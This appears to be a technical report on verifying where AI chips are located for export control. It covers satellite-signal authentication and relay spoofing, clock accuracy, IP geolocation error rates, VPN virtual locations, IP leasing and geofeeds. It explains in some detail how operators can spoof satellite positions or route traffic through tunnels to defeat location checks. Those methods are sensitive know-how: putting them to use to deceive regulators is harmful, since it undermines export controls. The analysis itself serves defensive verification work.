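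A message tag proves who wrote the data and that the data has not changed, but the position depends on when the signal arrived, which the tag doesn't cover. Even a fully secret ranging code proves only that the signal came from a real satellite and did not arrive early. It could still have arrived late.

Motallebighomi and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need an antenna at the location they want the receiver to report. Delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount changes the position a receiver calculates, while delaying them all equally does not. Their system received real signals near the target receiver, delayed each one separately and sent them on with their messages unaltered. This took less than 24 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the 30 seconds that OSNMA allows. They moved one receiver's reported position from the east coast of the United States to the northwest,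 a distance of almost 4,000 km, which is slightly more than the distance from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur.

Neither receiver in this test checked signatures, because commercial receivers could not do so in 2022. The claim that the attack defeats OSNMA therefore rested on the argument that a receiver would accept genuine messages that arrived on time. A later paper by Wang and colleagues supports that argument, describing a previous experiment in which a replay delayed by less than 30 seconds deceived a receiver that did check OSNMA.

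An attacker can only reuse signals from satellites that one of its antennas can receive. A satellite low in the southern sky over Kuala Lumpur may be below the horizon in Shanghai, so an attacker with a rack in Shanghai would need a receiver farther south to get its authenticated signal. Motallebighomi and colleagues estimate that two well-placed receivers, connected to a spoofer near the target, would be enough to cover most of the world. A verifier could still make spoofing harder by asking which satellites the receiver tracked and comparing them with those that should have been in view.

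### How good the clock has to be

Replay delays the signal. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so the delay is 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km of fiber, and at least 19 milliseconds from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai. The receiver's clock appears to be wrong by that amount, which a receiver that already knew the right time would detect.

An ordinary receiver doesn't know the time that precisely. Quartz clocks run slightly fast or slow, and a clock that drifts by 10 parts per million is off by 5 milliseconds after 500 seconds:

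500 s × 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.005 s

So a little over eight minutes after its clock was last set correctly, the receiver can no longer tell the delay added by 1,000 km of fiber from its own drift. After about half an hour, it can't tell a genuine signal from one relayed between Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. The table gives the same calculation for other clock errors, for relays by fiber and by radio, which is about 50% faster.

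| Error in the receiver's trusted time | Fiber relay that could go unnoticed | Radio relay that could go unnoticed | Time for a 10 ppm clock to drift this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth | 35 days |
| 5 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | 8 minutes |
| 0.5 milliseconds | 100 km | 150 km | 50 seconds |
| 1 microsecond | 200 m | 300 m | 0.1 seconds |

A clock without outside correction thus can stay accurate enough for about a month for OSNMA to reject forged messages, but it can stay accurate enough to detect a relay for only a few minutes. To detect relays reliably, the receiver needs trusted time from outside or a far better clock that the operator can't access.

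The signals themselves can't supply the time, because they are what the verifier is trying to check. The time could come over a network, but the operator controls the network and can delay the messages. If a receiver asks a trusted server for the time and the answer takes 38 milliseconds to arrive, the server could have written it at any point in that interval. A receiver that assumes the midpoint may be wrong by up to 19 milliseconds, which is the delay from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai. To detect a relay between those cities, the answer has to come back in less than 38 milliseconds. Light in fiber needs at least that long for the round trip, so if the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a quick enough answer already shows that the rack isn't in Shanghai, and the satellite signal adds nothing.

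The same limit applies when the verifier uses its own clock, as in the random-number check. That check easily catches a recording from last month, but it can't catch a relay that adds a few milliseconds unless the chip replies within a few milliseconds.

An atomic clock inside the chip's tamper-resistant casing would remove the need to get the time over the network. A clock accurate to one part in ten billion would take about a year and a half to drift by 5 milliseconds. Atomic clocks the size of a matchbox exist, but they cost thousands of dollars and would have to keep running through shipping and power cuts. The price might be acceptable on a server worth several hundred thousand dollars. In a large data center with thousands of chips, one clock per rack would be more realistic, though the verifier would also have to confirm that each chip was in the same rack as the clock.

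Even a perfect clock leaves one gap. When an attacker delays each signal separately, the receiver's clock must appear late by a time t that satisfies

t ≥ max_i (‖x − s_i‖ − ‖x′ − s_i‖) / c

where x is the place where the attacker picked up the signals and x′ is the false position. Tippenhauer and colleagues derive this bound for military signals, but it holds for any signal that an attacker can delay but not forge. If the attacker uses only satellites that are farther from x′ than from x, the bound is zero or less and the clock need not appear late at all. A receiver that normally tracks satellites in every direction would then find them bunched on one side of the sky, so the list of tracked satellites matters even when the clock is good.

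### Receivers with several antennas

A receiver can also look for signs of spoofing in the way signals arrive. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a spoofer usually transmits from one antenna or a few. Tippenhauer and colleagues propose a test that uses several ordinary receivers in a fixed arrangement, for example on the deck of a cargo ship. If a single antenna is sending false signals, all the receivers compute the same position. An attacker with more antennas can try to preserve the distances between the computed positions, but each added receiver leaves fewer places to transmit from. With five or more receivers, there is at most one place from which the attacker can transmit each imitated satellite's signal.

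This test authenticates the directions and relative timing of the signals, and it needs no change to the satellites and no secret key. It works on a ship because the attacker has to transmit through the air to receivers they don't control. Motallebighomi and colleagues accept that measuring the direction of arrival could help detect their own attack, but say more research is needed into whether several antennas can imitate the right directions.

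In a data center the test is much weaker, because an operator that can reach the antennas can feed each receiver separately with signals that match its position in the arrangement. The test would help only if the antennas were in a housing that the verifier had sealed.

### Where a satellite position is still worth having

Authenticated satellite positions could help most at sites near a border, such as IAPS's example of Gdansk, about 100 km from Kaliningrad. Internet reply times are usually too imprecise to tell the two cities apart, but a satellite fix is easily precise enough. However, someone could relay satellite signals from Gdansk to a receiver in Kaliningrad. A direct radio link would delay the signals by a third of a millisecond, so the receiver needs trusted time more accurate than that to detect the relay. A clock that drifts by 10 parts per million would be off by a third of a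 millisecond after 33 seconds, while an atomic clock that stayed within one part in ten billion would take 38 days.

In such a case the verifier's own technician could install several sealed antennas, connected to a receiver in the rack that checks OSNMA and has its own trusted clock. The clock would also reduce the problem of the antenna cable's unknown length, because a receiver that knows the right time can measure the cable's delay. If the cable suddenly seems 100 km long, the verifier has good reason to send an inspector. Measuring a cable of a hundred meters would require a clock accurate to about half a microsecond, but detecting a move to Kaliningrad requires much less accuracy.

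A technician would have to reset the clock every month or so, and could check the seals on the same visit. The site near Kuala Lumpur is far from any forbidden country, so a trusted landmark server in the city could support the exclusion claim without any antenna.

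## How an IP address is given a place, and how often the place is wrong

Satellite positioning needs an antenna, a view of the sky and, if the operator might cheat, a trusted clock, but IP geolocation needs none of these. When the servers near Kuala Lumpur connect to the verifier over the internet, the verifier sees an IP address and can look it up in a commercial database, which returns a country and often a city. The lookup costs almost nothing and needs no change to the chip. But the database can give the wrong country even if the operator is honest and the rack has never moved, so the verifier needs to know how often that happens.

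### How a database fills in the location

An IP address doesn't encode a location. Networks announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and routers forward data based on these announcements, which don't include locations either. A company can use the same block in Frankfurt this year and in Kuala Lumpur next year.

A geolocation database lists such blocks with one location for each. The companies that sell these databases have to infer the locations from clues. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) lists registry records, routing data, geofeeds and delay measurements among them. Gasser works for IPinfo, one of these companies, and co-wrote several of the studies below, so he has a conflict of interest where they compare IPinfo with its competitors.

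Locating an IP address usually starts with its registry record. Five regional registries hand out addresses, and APNIC, the one for Asia and the Pacific, covers Malaysia. Each record names the organization that holds a block of addresses and usually gives a mailing address or at least a country. The record is a good guide to the continent. In *WHEREIS*, Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser (2026) timed replies from 62,084 blocks of IPv4 addresses (the older and scarcer of the two kinds in use) and found 98.2 percent of them consistent with the region of both the registry and the holder. They counted a block as out of place only if the speed of light ruled out its region, so the real share is probably somewhat lower. An employee of one registry told them that the registry checks compliance before handing out addresses but has no regular procedure for checking afterwards.

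Router names give finer detail, because network engineers often put a city or airport code in them. *A Look at Router Geolocation in Public and Commercial Databases* (Gharaibeh, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports an address whose router name contained "dllstx", for Dallas, Texas, in 2016 and "miamfl", for Miami, a year later. Software can read these codes automatically, but engineers don't always follow their own conventions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) describes a router with "mct", the airport code for Muscat, Oman, in its name, although its reply times put it in North America.

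A geofeed is a file in which the holder of a block of IP addresses publishes where it uses them. Under RFC 8805, a public specification, each line gives a block, a country code and, optionally, a region and a city. Another specification, RFC 9632, lets the holder link to the file from the block's registry record. According to *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* (2025), engineers introduced geofeeds because the other methods go out of date when an internet provider renumbers its network.

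Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, counted more than 5,000 geofeeds in November 2026, covering nearly 335 million IPv4 addresses, about ten times as many as an earlier study found in 2023. Each week 12 to 20 percent of the links failed, and about one in five of the files that did download broke the format rules. One geofeed placed a block in Sydney and another placed it in Singapore, while a garbled line in the first file probably meant Hong Kong. Entries conflicted over the country for only about 1,200 of 1.6 million blocks, but comparing entries can't reveal a wrong location when a block appears only once. RFC 9632 also allows holders to sign their geofeeds, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed files.

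User reports are another source of location data. HostIP, one of five databases that Poese, Uhlig and colleagues examined in *IP Geolocation Databases* (2011), consisted of contributions from its users. A website that receives a phone's GPS position also sees the phone's IP address and can link the two. This works well for homes, where phones share an address with everything else on the Wi-Fi, but it provides little information about data centers because few people browse the web from the servers there.

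Delay measurements can check all of these clues. The database company times the replies from an address much as a landmark server would time a chip's. The signal travels there and back at the speed of light in fiber, so

distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from an IP address in 2 milliseconds, the machine that replied is within 200 km. That rules out Singapore but not Sumatra. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. IPinfo runs more than 1,300 servers in 170 countries for this purpose. The delay-based checks proposed for AI chips use the same physics, but in IP geolocation any machine at the address can send the reply, and nothing ties the reply to a particular chip.

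Poese and colleagues complained that the database companies kept their methods secret. Outsiders still have to judge the databases mostly by their results.

### Home connections and schools

To measure accuracy, researchers need addresses whose location they know from another source. Poese and colleagues had 357 address blocks from a large European internet provider, along with the coordinates of the sites where the provider used them. The databases they checked gave the right country for 96 to 98 percent of the addresses, but their city locations were commonly wrong by several hundred kilometers in a country 800 km across. Splitting the provider's blocks into smaller pieces should have made the databases more precise, but it added new errors. The paper was an editorial note without peer review and covered one provider in one country, but later work has also found that databases are more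 accurate for countries than for cities.

The largest recent independent test of IP geolocation databases is *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Virginia Tech. It compared four databases (MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP) with 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Some observations came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report where the devices are. The rest came from speed tests at 4,872 schools with known positions, mostly in poorer countries. Each database put fewer than 1 percent of the observations in the wrong country.

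Distance errors varied much more. On fixed connections the median error was 3 to 16 km, depending on the database, and even 3 km is too coarse to support a claim about a specific site. On mobile networks the median was 179 to 207 km. In Asia, 53 to 61 percent of the observations were placed more than 100 km from the true position, though nearly all were still in the right country. The researchers attribute much of this error to block size, because a database gives one location for each block of addresses, and about 70 percent of the mobile blocks they could check contained users more than 100 km apart.

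An error rate below 1 percent would be good enough for a country claim, but there are two reasons to think the true rate is higher. Marques and Gasser point out that RIPE Atlas publishes the locations of its devices, so a database company could copy them. The Virginia Tech team also removed addresses that appeared at more than one school, since these probably belonged to shared gateways. That was sensible for their purpose, but data centers usually connect through gateways too.

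### Servers and routers

In 2017, Gharaibeh and colleagues tested four geolocation databases on routers, because earlier studies had mostly measured the addresses of ordinary users. They concluded that the databases were not reliable for locating routers, and that even the country could be wrong too often. Their test used 16,586 router addresses with known cities. Some were located from the routers' names, using naming rules the operators had confirmed. The others belonged to routers that answered a RIPE Atlas device within half a millisecond, and so had to be within 50 km of it. In a larger set of 1.64 million router addresses, all four databases agreed on the country for about 96 percent, but Gharaibeh and colleagues warn that such agreement may only mean that the databases copied the same faulty registry record.

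Marques and Gasser found the same weakness in 2026, using 2.3 billion timing measurements from RIPE Atlas to check whether each database's locations were physically possible. On the last day of their study, the listed country was possible for 93.6 to 98.7 percent of IPv4 addresses. The other 1.3 to 6.4 percent were almost certainly wrong, because no signal could have made the trip in time unless the measuring device's own location was recorded incorrectly. The true error rate must be higher, since a wrong country can easily be consistent with the reply times. Locations were less reliable for routers than for other addresses. MaxMind's coordinates were possible for 96.9 percent of non-router addresses but only 78.7 percent of routers, while IPinfo's fell only from 98.9 to 96.1 percent.

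Leung and Gasser's study comes closest to the case of an AI data center. They collected 4,487 looking glasses, which are public test servers that hosting companies and network operators run so that customers can try out a connection. They discarded those that had no stated city or whose stated location was impossible given IPinfo's timing measurements. For the roughly 2,750 IPv4 addresses that remained, DB-IP, IP2Location and MaxMind gave the right country 56 to 65 percent of the time and the right city 16 to 30 percent of the time. IPinfo gave the right country 95.7 percent of the time and the right city 78.3 percent of the time.

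IPinfo's lead deserves some suspicion because both researchers work there and used the company's own timing network to decide which servers counted as correctly located. However, that check removed only 56 IPv4 addresses, too few to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. IPinfo could also have copied the locations that the hosting companies publish, but so could its competitors. A company with servers in 170 countries could plausibly locate other servers better than one that relies on registry records, but nobody independent of IPinfo seems to have confirmed its lead for data centers.

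The poor results for the other three are probably somewhat worse than a typical AI data center would see. Companies that run looking glasses tend to rent out servers in many countries, often using address blocks registered in just one of them. A large site that has used the same block for years and has an accurate geofeed should do better. But new sites and small cloud companies with rented addresses resemble the companies in the sample, and regulators are most likely to worry about them.

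### Why an honest operator's address lands in the wrong country

The most common reason for a wrong location is probably that a company uses its addresses somewhere other than where it registered them. American registry staff told Beverly and colleagues about a hosting provider that used North American addresses in a Tokyo data center for an end user in Estonia. The staff stressed that this didn't break their rules. A cloud company with headquarters in Singapore could likewise use Singaporean addresses in a data center near Kuala Lumpur, with no intent to deceive, and a database that relied on the registry would then place that data center in Singapore.

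Some databases rely on the registry's region. Beverly and colleagues checked how often databases agreed with their timing measurements when those placed address blocks outside that region. Depending on the region, DB-IP also placed 7 to 38 percent of these blocks outside it, MaxMind 19 to 47 percent and IPinfo 65 to 92 percent.

Addresses also move. IPv4 addresses are scarce enough that companies sell and lease them. Beverly and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.1 percent of the IPv4 space is leased, though leasing accounted for only a minority of the misplaced blocks they found. Addresses also move within a single network. About 7 percent of the router addresses that Gharaibeh and colleagues located from the routers' names had moved 16 months later. Some databases take longer than others to reflect a move, and a record may never be corrected. When Beverly and colleagues reported ten doubtful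 African blocks to IPXO, a leasing company, IPXO corrected the records of two. Customers disputed the findings for two more, and IPXO could get no confirmation for the other six.

Satellite and mobile connections reach the internet at a gateway that may be far from the user. In the Virginia Tech study, IP2Location and MaxMind each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A data center normally connects by fiber, so this error matters only for remote sites or backup links.

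Databases may also disagree about an address or have no location for it. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) looked up 52,784 addresses that had responded along internet paths. DB-IP, IPinfo and IP2Location each had a location for more than 92 percent of them, but MaxMind had one for only 46 percent. A verifier that consults several databases needs to decide in advance how to handle conflicts and missing locations, or it will be tempted to choose the answer that fits its suspicions.

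### The address belongs to a gateway

Even a perfect database would not locate the accelerator. An accelerator normally has no public address. Its host computer usually has a private address that works only within the data center's network. When the host sends a message outside that network, a gateway replaces the private address with its own public one. The verifier therefore looks up the gateway's address, which thousands of machines may share.

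Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because the chip signs only the message, and the gateway adds the public return address afterwards. The chip usually doesn't have access to that address.

If 1,000 accelerators share a gateway, looking up each one gives the verifier the same location 1,000 times. The gateway may also legitimately be in another country, because many companies send traffic from all their sites through security equipment at headquarters. If the operator's headquarters are in Singapore, a database can correctly return Singapore for the gateway while the rack is in Malaysia. The accuracy studies test only whether the database has located the address correctly, so their figures leave out this source of false alarms.

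### How many honest clusters the verifier would flag

Suppose that 1,000 clusters are all in the countries their licenses name, and each reaches the verifier through its own gateway in that country. The verifier looks up every address and flags a cluster if the database gives a different country. If the database gives the wrong country for a share e of addresses, the expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × e. Published error rates differ widely, so this number does too.

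| Source of the error rate | Addresses tested | Wrong country | Honest clusters flagged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and colleagues, each of four databases | Mostly homes and schools | Under 1% | Fewer than 10 |
| Poese and colleagues | One European provider | 2–4% | 20–40 |
| Leung and Gasser, IPinfo | Looking glasses, IPv4 | 4.3% | 43 |
| Leung and Gasser, IPinfo | Looking glasses, IPv6 | 31.2% | 312 |
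| Leung and Gasser, DB-IP (paid) | Looking glasses, IPv4 | 35.3% | 353 |
| Leung and Gasser, MaxMind | Looking glasses, IPv4 | 41.3% | 413 |
| Leung and Gasser, IP2Location | Looking glasses, IPv4 | 43.7% | 437 |

If there are also 10 smuggled clusters, and we generously assume the database catches all of them, IPinfo's IPv4 error rate gives the verifier 53 flags, of which 10, or 19 percent, are real. MaxMind's gives 423 flags, of which about 2 percent are real. An inspector could work through 53 flags in a few months, but 423 would occupy an enforcement office for years, and the staff would probably learn to ignore them.

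The number of false alarms also depends on which claim is checked. If the database places a Malaysian cluster in Singapore, the cluster fails a check that it is in Malaysia but passes a check that it is outside the forbidden countries. The second check would therefore produce fewer false alarms than the table shows, perhaps far fewer, but none of these studies reports how often a database wrongly places an address in China or another forbidden country.

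Checking again next week won't help much, because the errors are not random. An entry stays wrong until someone corrects it, and one wrong entry affects every machine in its block. The 167 Fijian connections made up at least 45 percent of all the wrong-country cases for each of the two databases concerned. The verifier might get most of its 43 false alarms from the same two or three companies that lease their addresses, month after month.

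An honest company in that position can publish a geofeed, update its registry record or write to the database companies. After a while the lookup will probably return Malaysia, because the company itself reported that location.

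## How an operator can make an IP address appear in another country

If a geolocation database places a company's IP address in the wrong country, the company can correct the error by publishing where it uses the address. A dishonest company can publish a false location in the same way, or leave the records alone and send its traffic through a machine in the country where it wants to appear. Vendors openly sell both methods as services, often to customers who only want to watch another country's television, and researchers have measured how well they mislead databases.

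### The last machine to handle the message

Each packet of data sent over the internet carries a source address, to which the recipient replies. A machine that forwards packets for others can replace that address with its own, so that it receives the replies and can pass them on. A data center's gateway does this for the servers behind it, and a proxy does it for any connection sent through it. A virtual private network (VPN) carries a computer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to an exit server, which then substitutes its own address. The recipient sees only the address of the last machine that made such a substitution, and nothing in the packet shows where the traffic began.

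Suppose the operator near Kuala Lumpur has secretly moved its rack to Shanghai. If it connects the rack to a Chinese internet provider, the verifier will see a Chinese address, and the database will very probably return China. But the operator could leave its gateway in Malaysia and connect the rack to it through a private tunnel. The verifier would then see the same address as before the move. The database would correctly place that address in Malaysia, where the gateway is, so a more accurate database would not expose the move.

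Finding a tunnel would not settle the matter either, because honest companies routinely use private tunnels to connect their sites.

### VPN exits that are not where the provider claims

VPN companies compete on the number of countries they offer. Many of their customers only need to appear to be in a country, so they care more about where geolocation databases list a VPN server than where it is. A smuggler likewise wants a chip to appear to be in a country where it isn't, so the VPN business is a useful guide to how easily these databases can be misled.

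According to Carnegie Mellon University, its doctoral student Zachary Weinberg was using a VPN to study censorship in Saudi Arabia when he didn't get the expected notice that gambling sites were prohibited there. The "Saudi" servers turned out to be in Germany. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues then tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies, which claimed locations in 222 countries and territories (*How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, 2018). One company's advertised locations included North Korea and covered all but seven of the world's sovereign states.

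The researchers located the servers by timing messages between them and several hundred devices at known places, mostly in the RIPE Atlas network. About 90 percent of the VPN servers ignored direct timing requests, so a computer in Frankfurt sent messages through each server to the devices. That time included the trip between Frankfurt and the server, which the researchers had to subtract. To measure it, the computer sent a message to itself through the server. Such a message makes the round trip between Frankfurt and the server twice, so one round trip is about half the total:

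RTT(server–device) = RTT(Frankfurt–server–device) − 0.49 × RTT(Frankfurt–server–Frankfurt)

Round-trip times limit how far away a server can be. Suppose a computer in Frankfurt sends messages through the server. The round trip to a device in Prague takes 14 milliseconds, and the round trip back to Frankfurt itself takes 20. The method attributes 9.8 of those 20 milliseconds to the round trip between Frankfurt and the server. Subtracting 9.8 from 14 leaves 4.2 milliseconds for the round trip between the server and Prague, so the server is at most about 420 km from Prague, which rules out Saudi Arabia. Each device gives a circle like this, and the server must be where the circles overlap. On 190 test computers whose owners had reported their positions, the final version of the method always produced a region that contained the reported position.

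The claimed country was false for 638 of the 2,269 servers (28 percent), because it lay entirely outside the region where the server could be. For 401 of these, even the continent was wrong. The claim was credible for 989 servers (44 percent), and the timing was inconclusive for the other 642. Servers with false locations tended to be in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Five of the seven companies were among the 20 that listed the most countries, so false claims may have been less common in the industry as a whole.

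Weinberg and colleagues also looked up the servers in five commercial databases, and all five matched the VPN companies' claimed locations more often than the timing measurements did. For one company, the timing measurements were consistent with at most 61 percent of the claimed locations, while each database matched at least 91 percent. The researchers suspect that VPN companies influence what the databases record, though they have no hard evidence.

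Newer measurements show that the practice continues. In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, updated in April 2026, IPinfo employees Dowling, Martins and Donnini report on about 150,000 exit addresses from 20 VPN companies. Seventeen of the companies had traffic leaving from a different country than the one they claimed. The industry calls such an exit a virtual location. Five companies advertised an exit in the Bahamas, but in every case a server in Miami or New York got a reply from the exit within 0.42 milliseconds. The exits were therefore within about 42 km of those cities, and the nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km from Miami.

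IPinfo sells location data based on timing, so it profits from showing that its competitors' databases are wrong. Its percentages for each company combine virtual locations with locations it could not measure. But the Bahamas result is based on the speed of light, and anyone with a server in Miami can check it. IPinfo found about 8,000 cases in which widely used databases placed an exit in the wrong country, equal to about 5 percent of the addresses tested.

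Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) report a smaller check from outside the industry in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*. They needed reliable VPN exits for a study of websites in 14 countries and tested 221 addresses from four companies in the spring of 2025. They rejected 48 (22 percent), half because IPinfo's database put them in another country and half because a device in the same city did not get a reply within a millisecond. A slow reply does not prove that a server is elsewhere, however.

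These tests locate the exit, so they expose virtual locations, where the exit is not in the advertised country. They could not locate the customer behind the exit. If the Shanghai operator's exit really is in Kuala Lumpur, a timing test will place the address in Malaysia.

### Addresses for rent

An operator can also rent a block of addresses. *Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) defines leasing as providing a customer with IP addresses without also providing the internet connection. The lessee pays for temporary use of a block that the holder obtained from a registry. Often a broker connects the two. The lessee then announces the block from its own network or asks a cloud company to do so, and routers around the world soon deliver the block's traffic to the new location.

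An operator can lease IP addresses without any change to the registry record. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* (Degen, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sale has to go through the registries but a lease does not, because the block stays registered to the holder. Leases can be as short as one month. ARIN (2023), the registry for North America, notes that a lessee gets no permanent registration rights. The lessee's name may not appear in the public record. *Discussion: IPv4 leasing transparency in the RIPE Database*, a post on a European address policy mailing list, reports that more than half of a sample of 50 leased blocks did not identify the actual operator.

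A database that starts from the registry record will therefore give the holder's location until other evidence corrects it, which could take longer than the lease lasts. Du and colleagues looked at address blocks offered for lease on IPXO and found some that five databases placed on four continents. They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

To estimate how common leasing is, Du and colleagues looked for blocks announced by a network that had no known business relationship with the holder. They found 47,318 in April 2024, or 4.1 percent of the IPv4 blocks announced on the internet. Leased blocks are small, so they made up only 0.9 percent of the addresses. Beverly and colleagues quote the 4.1 percent as a share of address space, which overstates that share more than fourfold. On a test set of blocks whose status was known, 98 percent of the blocks the method classified as leased were leased,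 but it missed 18 percent of the leased blocks, mostly because they were not yet in use. Using a similar method, Li, Xu and Chung found in *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* that the number of leased blocks had grown from about 35,000 to 45,000 in four years.

Most of this is ordinary business. One company in the United Arab Emirates leased blocks to users in 44 countries. Leasing explains more of the mismatch between registry records and real locations in some regions than in others. Beverly and colleagues examined blocks whose locations fitted neither the registry's region nor the holder's. They found that 27.3 percent of such blocks from the North American registry were leased, but none of those from APNIC, the registry that covers Malaysia.

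Degen and colleagues found that leased address blocks were 2.89 times as likely as other blocks to be on a list of addresses involved in attacks, malware and similar activity. Some users rotate through leased blocks, dropping each one when it appears on such a list. But less than 1 percent of leased blocks were on the list used in the study, so a verifier that treated every lease as suspicious would mostly investigate honest companies.

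### A geofeed is the holder's own statement

A geofeed is useful because the holder of an IP address block usually knows best where the block is in use. But a holder with a reason to lie can publish a false location. If a geolocation database accepted the geofeed without checking it, an operator could make an address in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia without using a tunnel.

A signature under RFC 9632 would not stop an address holder from publishing a false location, because it is meant to show only that the holder of the block published the geofeed. *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* evaluated an earlier version of the signing scheme and found that it lacked key security features. A better scheme would stop outsiders from making claims about other people's addresses, and there is some need for that. According to Gasser's *Geoflaw*, 17 percent of geofeeds list IPv4 blocks whose registry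 record points to a different geofeed. In 26 percent of cases where geofeeds gave conflicting locations for a block, none of them was authoritative.

The virtual locations in the Bahamas depended on this kind of self-declaration. Dowling and colleagues explain that the registry data also lists the Bahamas because the VPN company declared it, and databases that don't time replies themselves repeat the claim. IPinfo's *IP Geolocation and Geofeeds* says that fraud "exists at scale" and argues that databases must verify what operators submit. IPinfo would benefit from customers believing this, but the VPN studies support it. A database that times replies can reject a geofeed that places a Shanghai server in Malaysia. But if a gateway really is in Malaysia, timing gives the database no grounds to reject an accurate geofeed for it, wherever the machines behind it are.

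### What a verifier can cross-check

A verifier that doubts a lookup can compare it with other evidence about the address.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timing the address itself | An address labeled Malaysian that answers from somewhere else | Anything behind an exit that is really in Malaysia |
| Route announcements | An address labeled Malaysian that a purely Chinese network announces | Exits on Malaysian networks, and networks that span several countries |
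| Registry history | A block that was sold or re-registered shortly before the claim | Leases, which registries do not process |
| Traceroute | A path that ends in the wrong country | Everything inside a tunnel, and routers that do not answer |
| Lists of VPN exits | Commercial VPNs with many customers | Private tunnels and newly leased addresses |

Route announcements are public, and several organizations archive them, so the verifier can see which network announces a block today and which did so last year. When a block is leased, a change in the announcing network may be the only public trace. Many holders also sign a route authorization, a record of which network may announce their block. Li and colleagues found that leased blocks are more likely than others to have one, but the record contains no location.

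These authorizations are also less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues showed that a dishonest lessor can publish one version to brokers and lessees and another to the rest of the internet, then take over the lessee's traffic without the lessee noticing. In tests on their own addresses, the attack succeeded 80.7 percent of the time on average. An honest operator that rents its addresses therefore has to trust its lessor, and a verifier should check the records from more than one place on the network.

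Traceroute lists the routers between two machines. It sends packets that expire after one step, then two, then three, and each router where a packet expires normally reports back with its own address. When the verifier runs traceroute toward the operator's address, the list stops at the exit. Running it from the rack to the verifier would in principle help more, but it would have to run on the operator's host computer, and the operator could falsify the results. A tunnel also shows up as a single step, however many routers it crosses. Even among ordinary VPN servers, about a third of those that Weinberg and colleagues examined discarded all the expiry reports, which makes it impossible to trace a path through them.

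Lists of VPN exits work for services with thousands of customers because anyone can subscribe and collect the addresses. They are less useful against a private tunnel, because only one company uses it and nobody outside that company has reason to list its exit. The lists also produce false alarms, since an honest operator may send its traffic through a commercial security service that looks much like a VPN. A license could require chips to reach the verifier without any VPN. The verifier would then not have to guess why an operator was using one, but it would still have to detect the tunnel.

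IAPS's outline for a verification system uses checks like these only as secondary evidence, to examine a suspicious timing result before anyone opens an investigation. It also suggests consulting internet providers, which could reveal more than the other checks because the Malaysian gateway's provider can see heavy encrypted traffic between the gateway and an address in China. However, the provider has to cooperate, and companies with Chinese branches have similar traffic for lawful reasons. An operator could also hide the Chinese address from the provider by routing the tunnel through a third country.

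### What a lookup is worth, and what a signature adds

An IP lookup can still catch an operator who makes no effort to hide a chip's location. A buyer in Shenzhen who got a rack third-hand may not know that its software contacts anyone, and may connect it directly to a Chinese provider. The lookup takes so little effort that there is little reason not to run it. But Brass and Aarne, in a paper for IAPS, do not consider methods of this kind secure enough where the operator has even a moderate incentive to cheat. GeoComply, which sells a timing-based alternative, likewise says in *Location verification for export controls* that IP databases alone are not designed to give the assurance that export compliance demands.

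A lookup that places a rack in its licensed country is weak evidence that the rack has not been moved. Suppose 1,000 clusters are in their licensed country and 10 have been smuggled out of it. The database puts 43 of the 1,000 in the wrong country, as IPinfo's error rate for IPv4 data center addresses would imply. If the operators of 8 smuggled clusters use a tunnel with an exit in the licensed country, the lookup flags 45 clusters, 2 of them smuggled. The other 965 pass, including 8 that are smuggled. The smuggled share is about 1 percent before the lookup and still 0.8 percent among the clusters that pass.

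Attestation, in which the chip signs the verifier's fresh random number, makes the chip's report harder to forge but doesn't stop an operator from making its IP address appear in another country. The IAPS outline notes that most accelerators can't run the whole exchange themselves, so the host computer has to carry it out for them. The host should relay the signed messages without being able to produce them. A tunnel extends this relay. It needs no key and doesn't change the message, so the signature is still valid when it arrives through Kuala Lumpur.

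Adding a location to the signed report would not help if the chip got that location from its host, because the signature would prove only that the chip had signed the word "Malaysia," which the operator had supplied. The verifier can be confident that this particular chip answered after the verifier sent the number. But unless it also times the reply, it can't tell whether the answer started in the hall near Kuala Lumpur or came from Shanghai through a gateway in that hall, which would take longer.

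## Wi-Fi and cellular positioning when the operator controls the radio environment

Wi-Fi and cellular positioning estimate a device's location from the radio signals that reach it. The device lists the transmitters it can detect, and a positioning service looks them up on a map. Phones do this constantly because GPS drains the battery and works poorly indoors. A network tunnel can carry a chip's messages from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur, but it can't change which radio signals reach the rack. For an accelerator in a data hall, the result depends on who chooses the transmitters and who handles the list.

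### How a list of access points becomes a position

A Wi-Fi access point is the radio that connects nearby devices to a network. It broadcasts a short message, called a beacon, about ten times a second. The beacon contains the network's name and a 48-bit identifier for the access point. Any device in range can read the beacon and measure its signal strength without joining the network. Access points rarely move once installed (*Your Signal, Their Data*, 2025), so they make good landmarks.

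The maps of Wi-Fi access points come mostly from phones. In *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, Rye and Levin (2024) explain that phones with a GPS position periodically send it to Apple or Google, along with the identifiers and signal strengths of nearby access points. When enough phones have reported an access point for long enough, the company adds it to its map. For *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) decrypted an iPhone's traffic on four car journeys and found such observations in batches, some of them 12 hours old.

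Another device can then look up the access points it detects. Google's service needs at least two identifiers and returns a position. Apple's returns the positions of the access points and leaves the device to work out its own. The companies don't publish their algorithms, but the simplest method is a weighted average:

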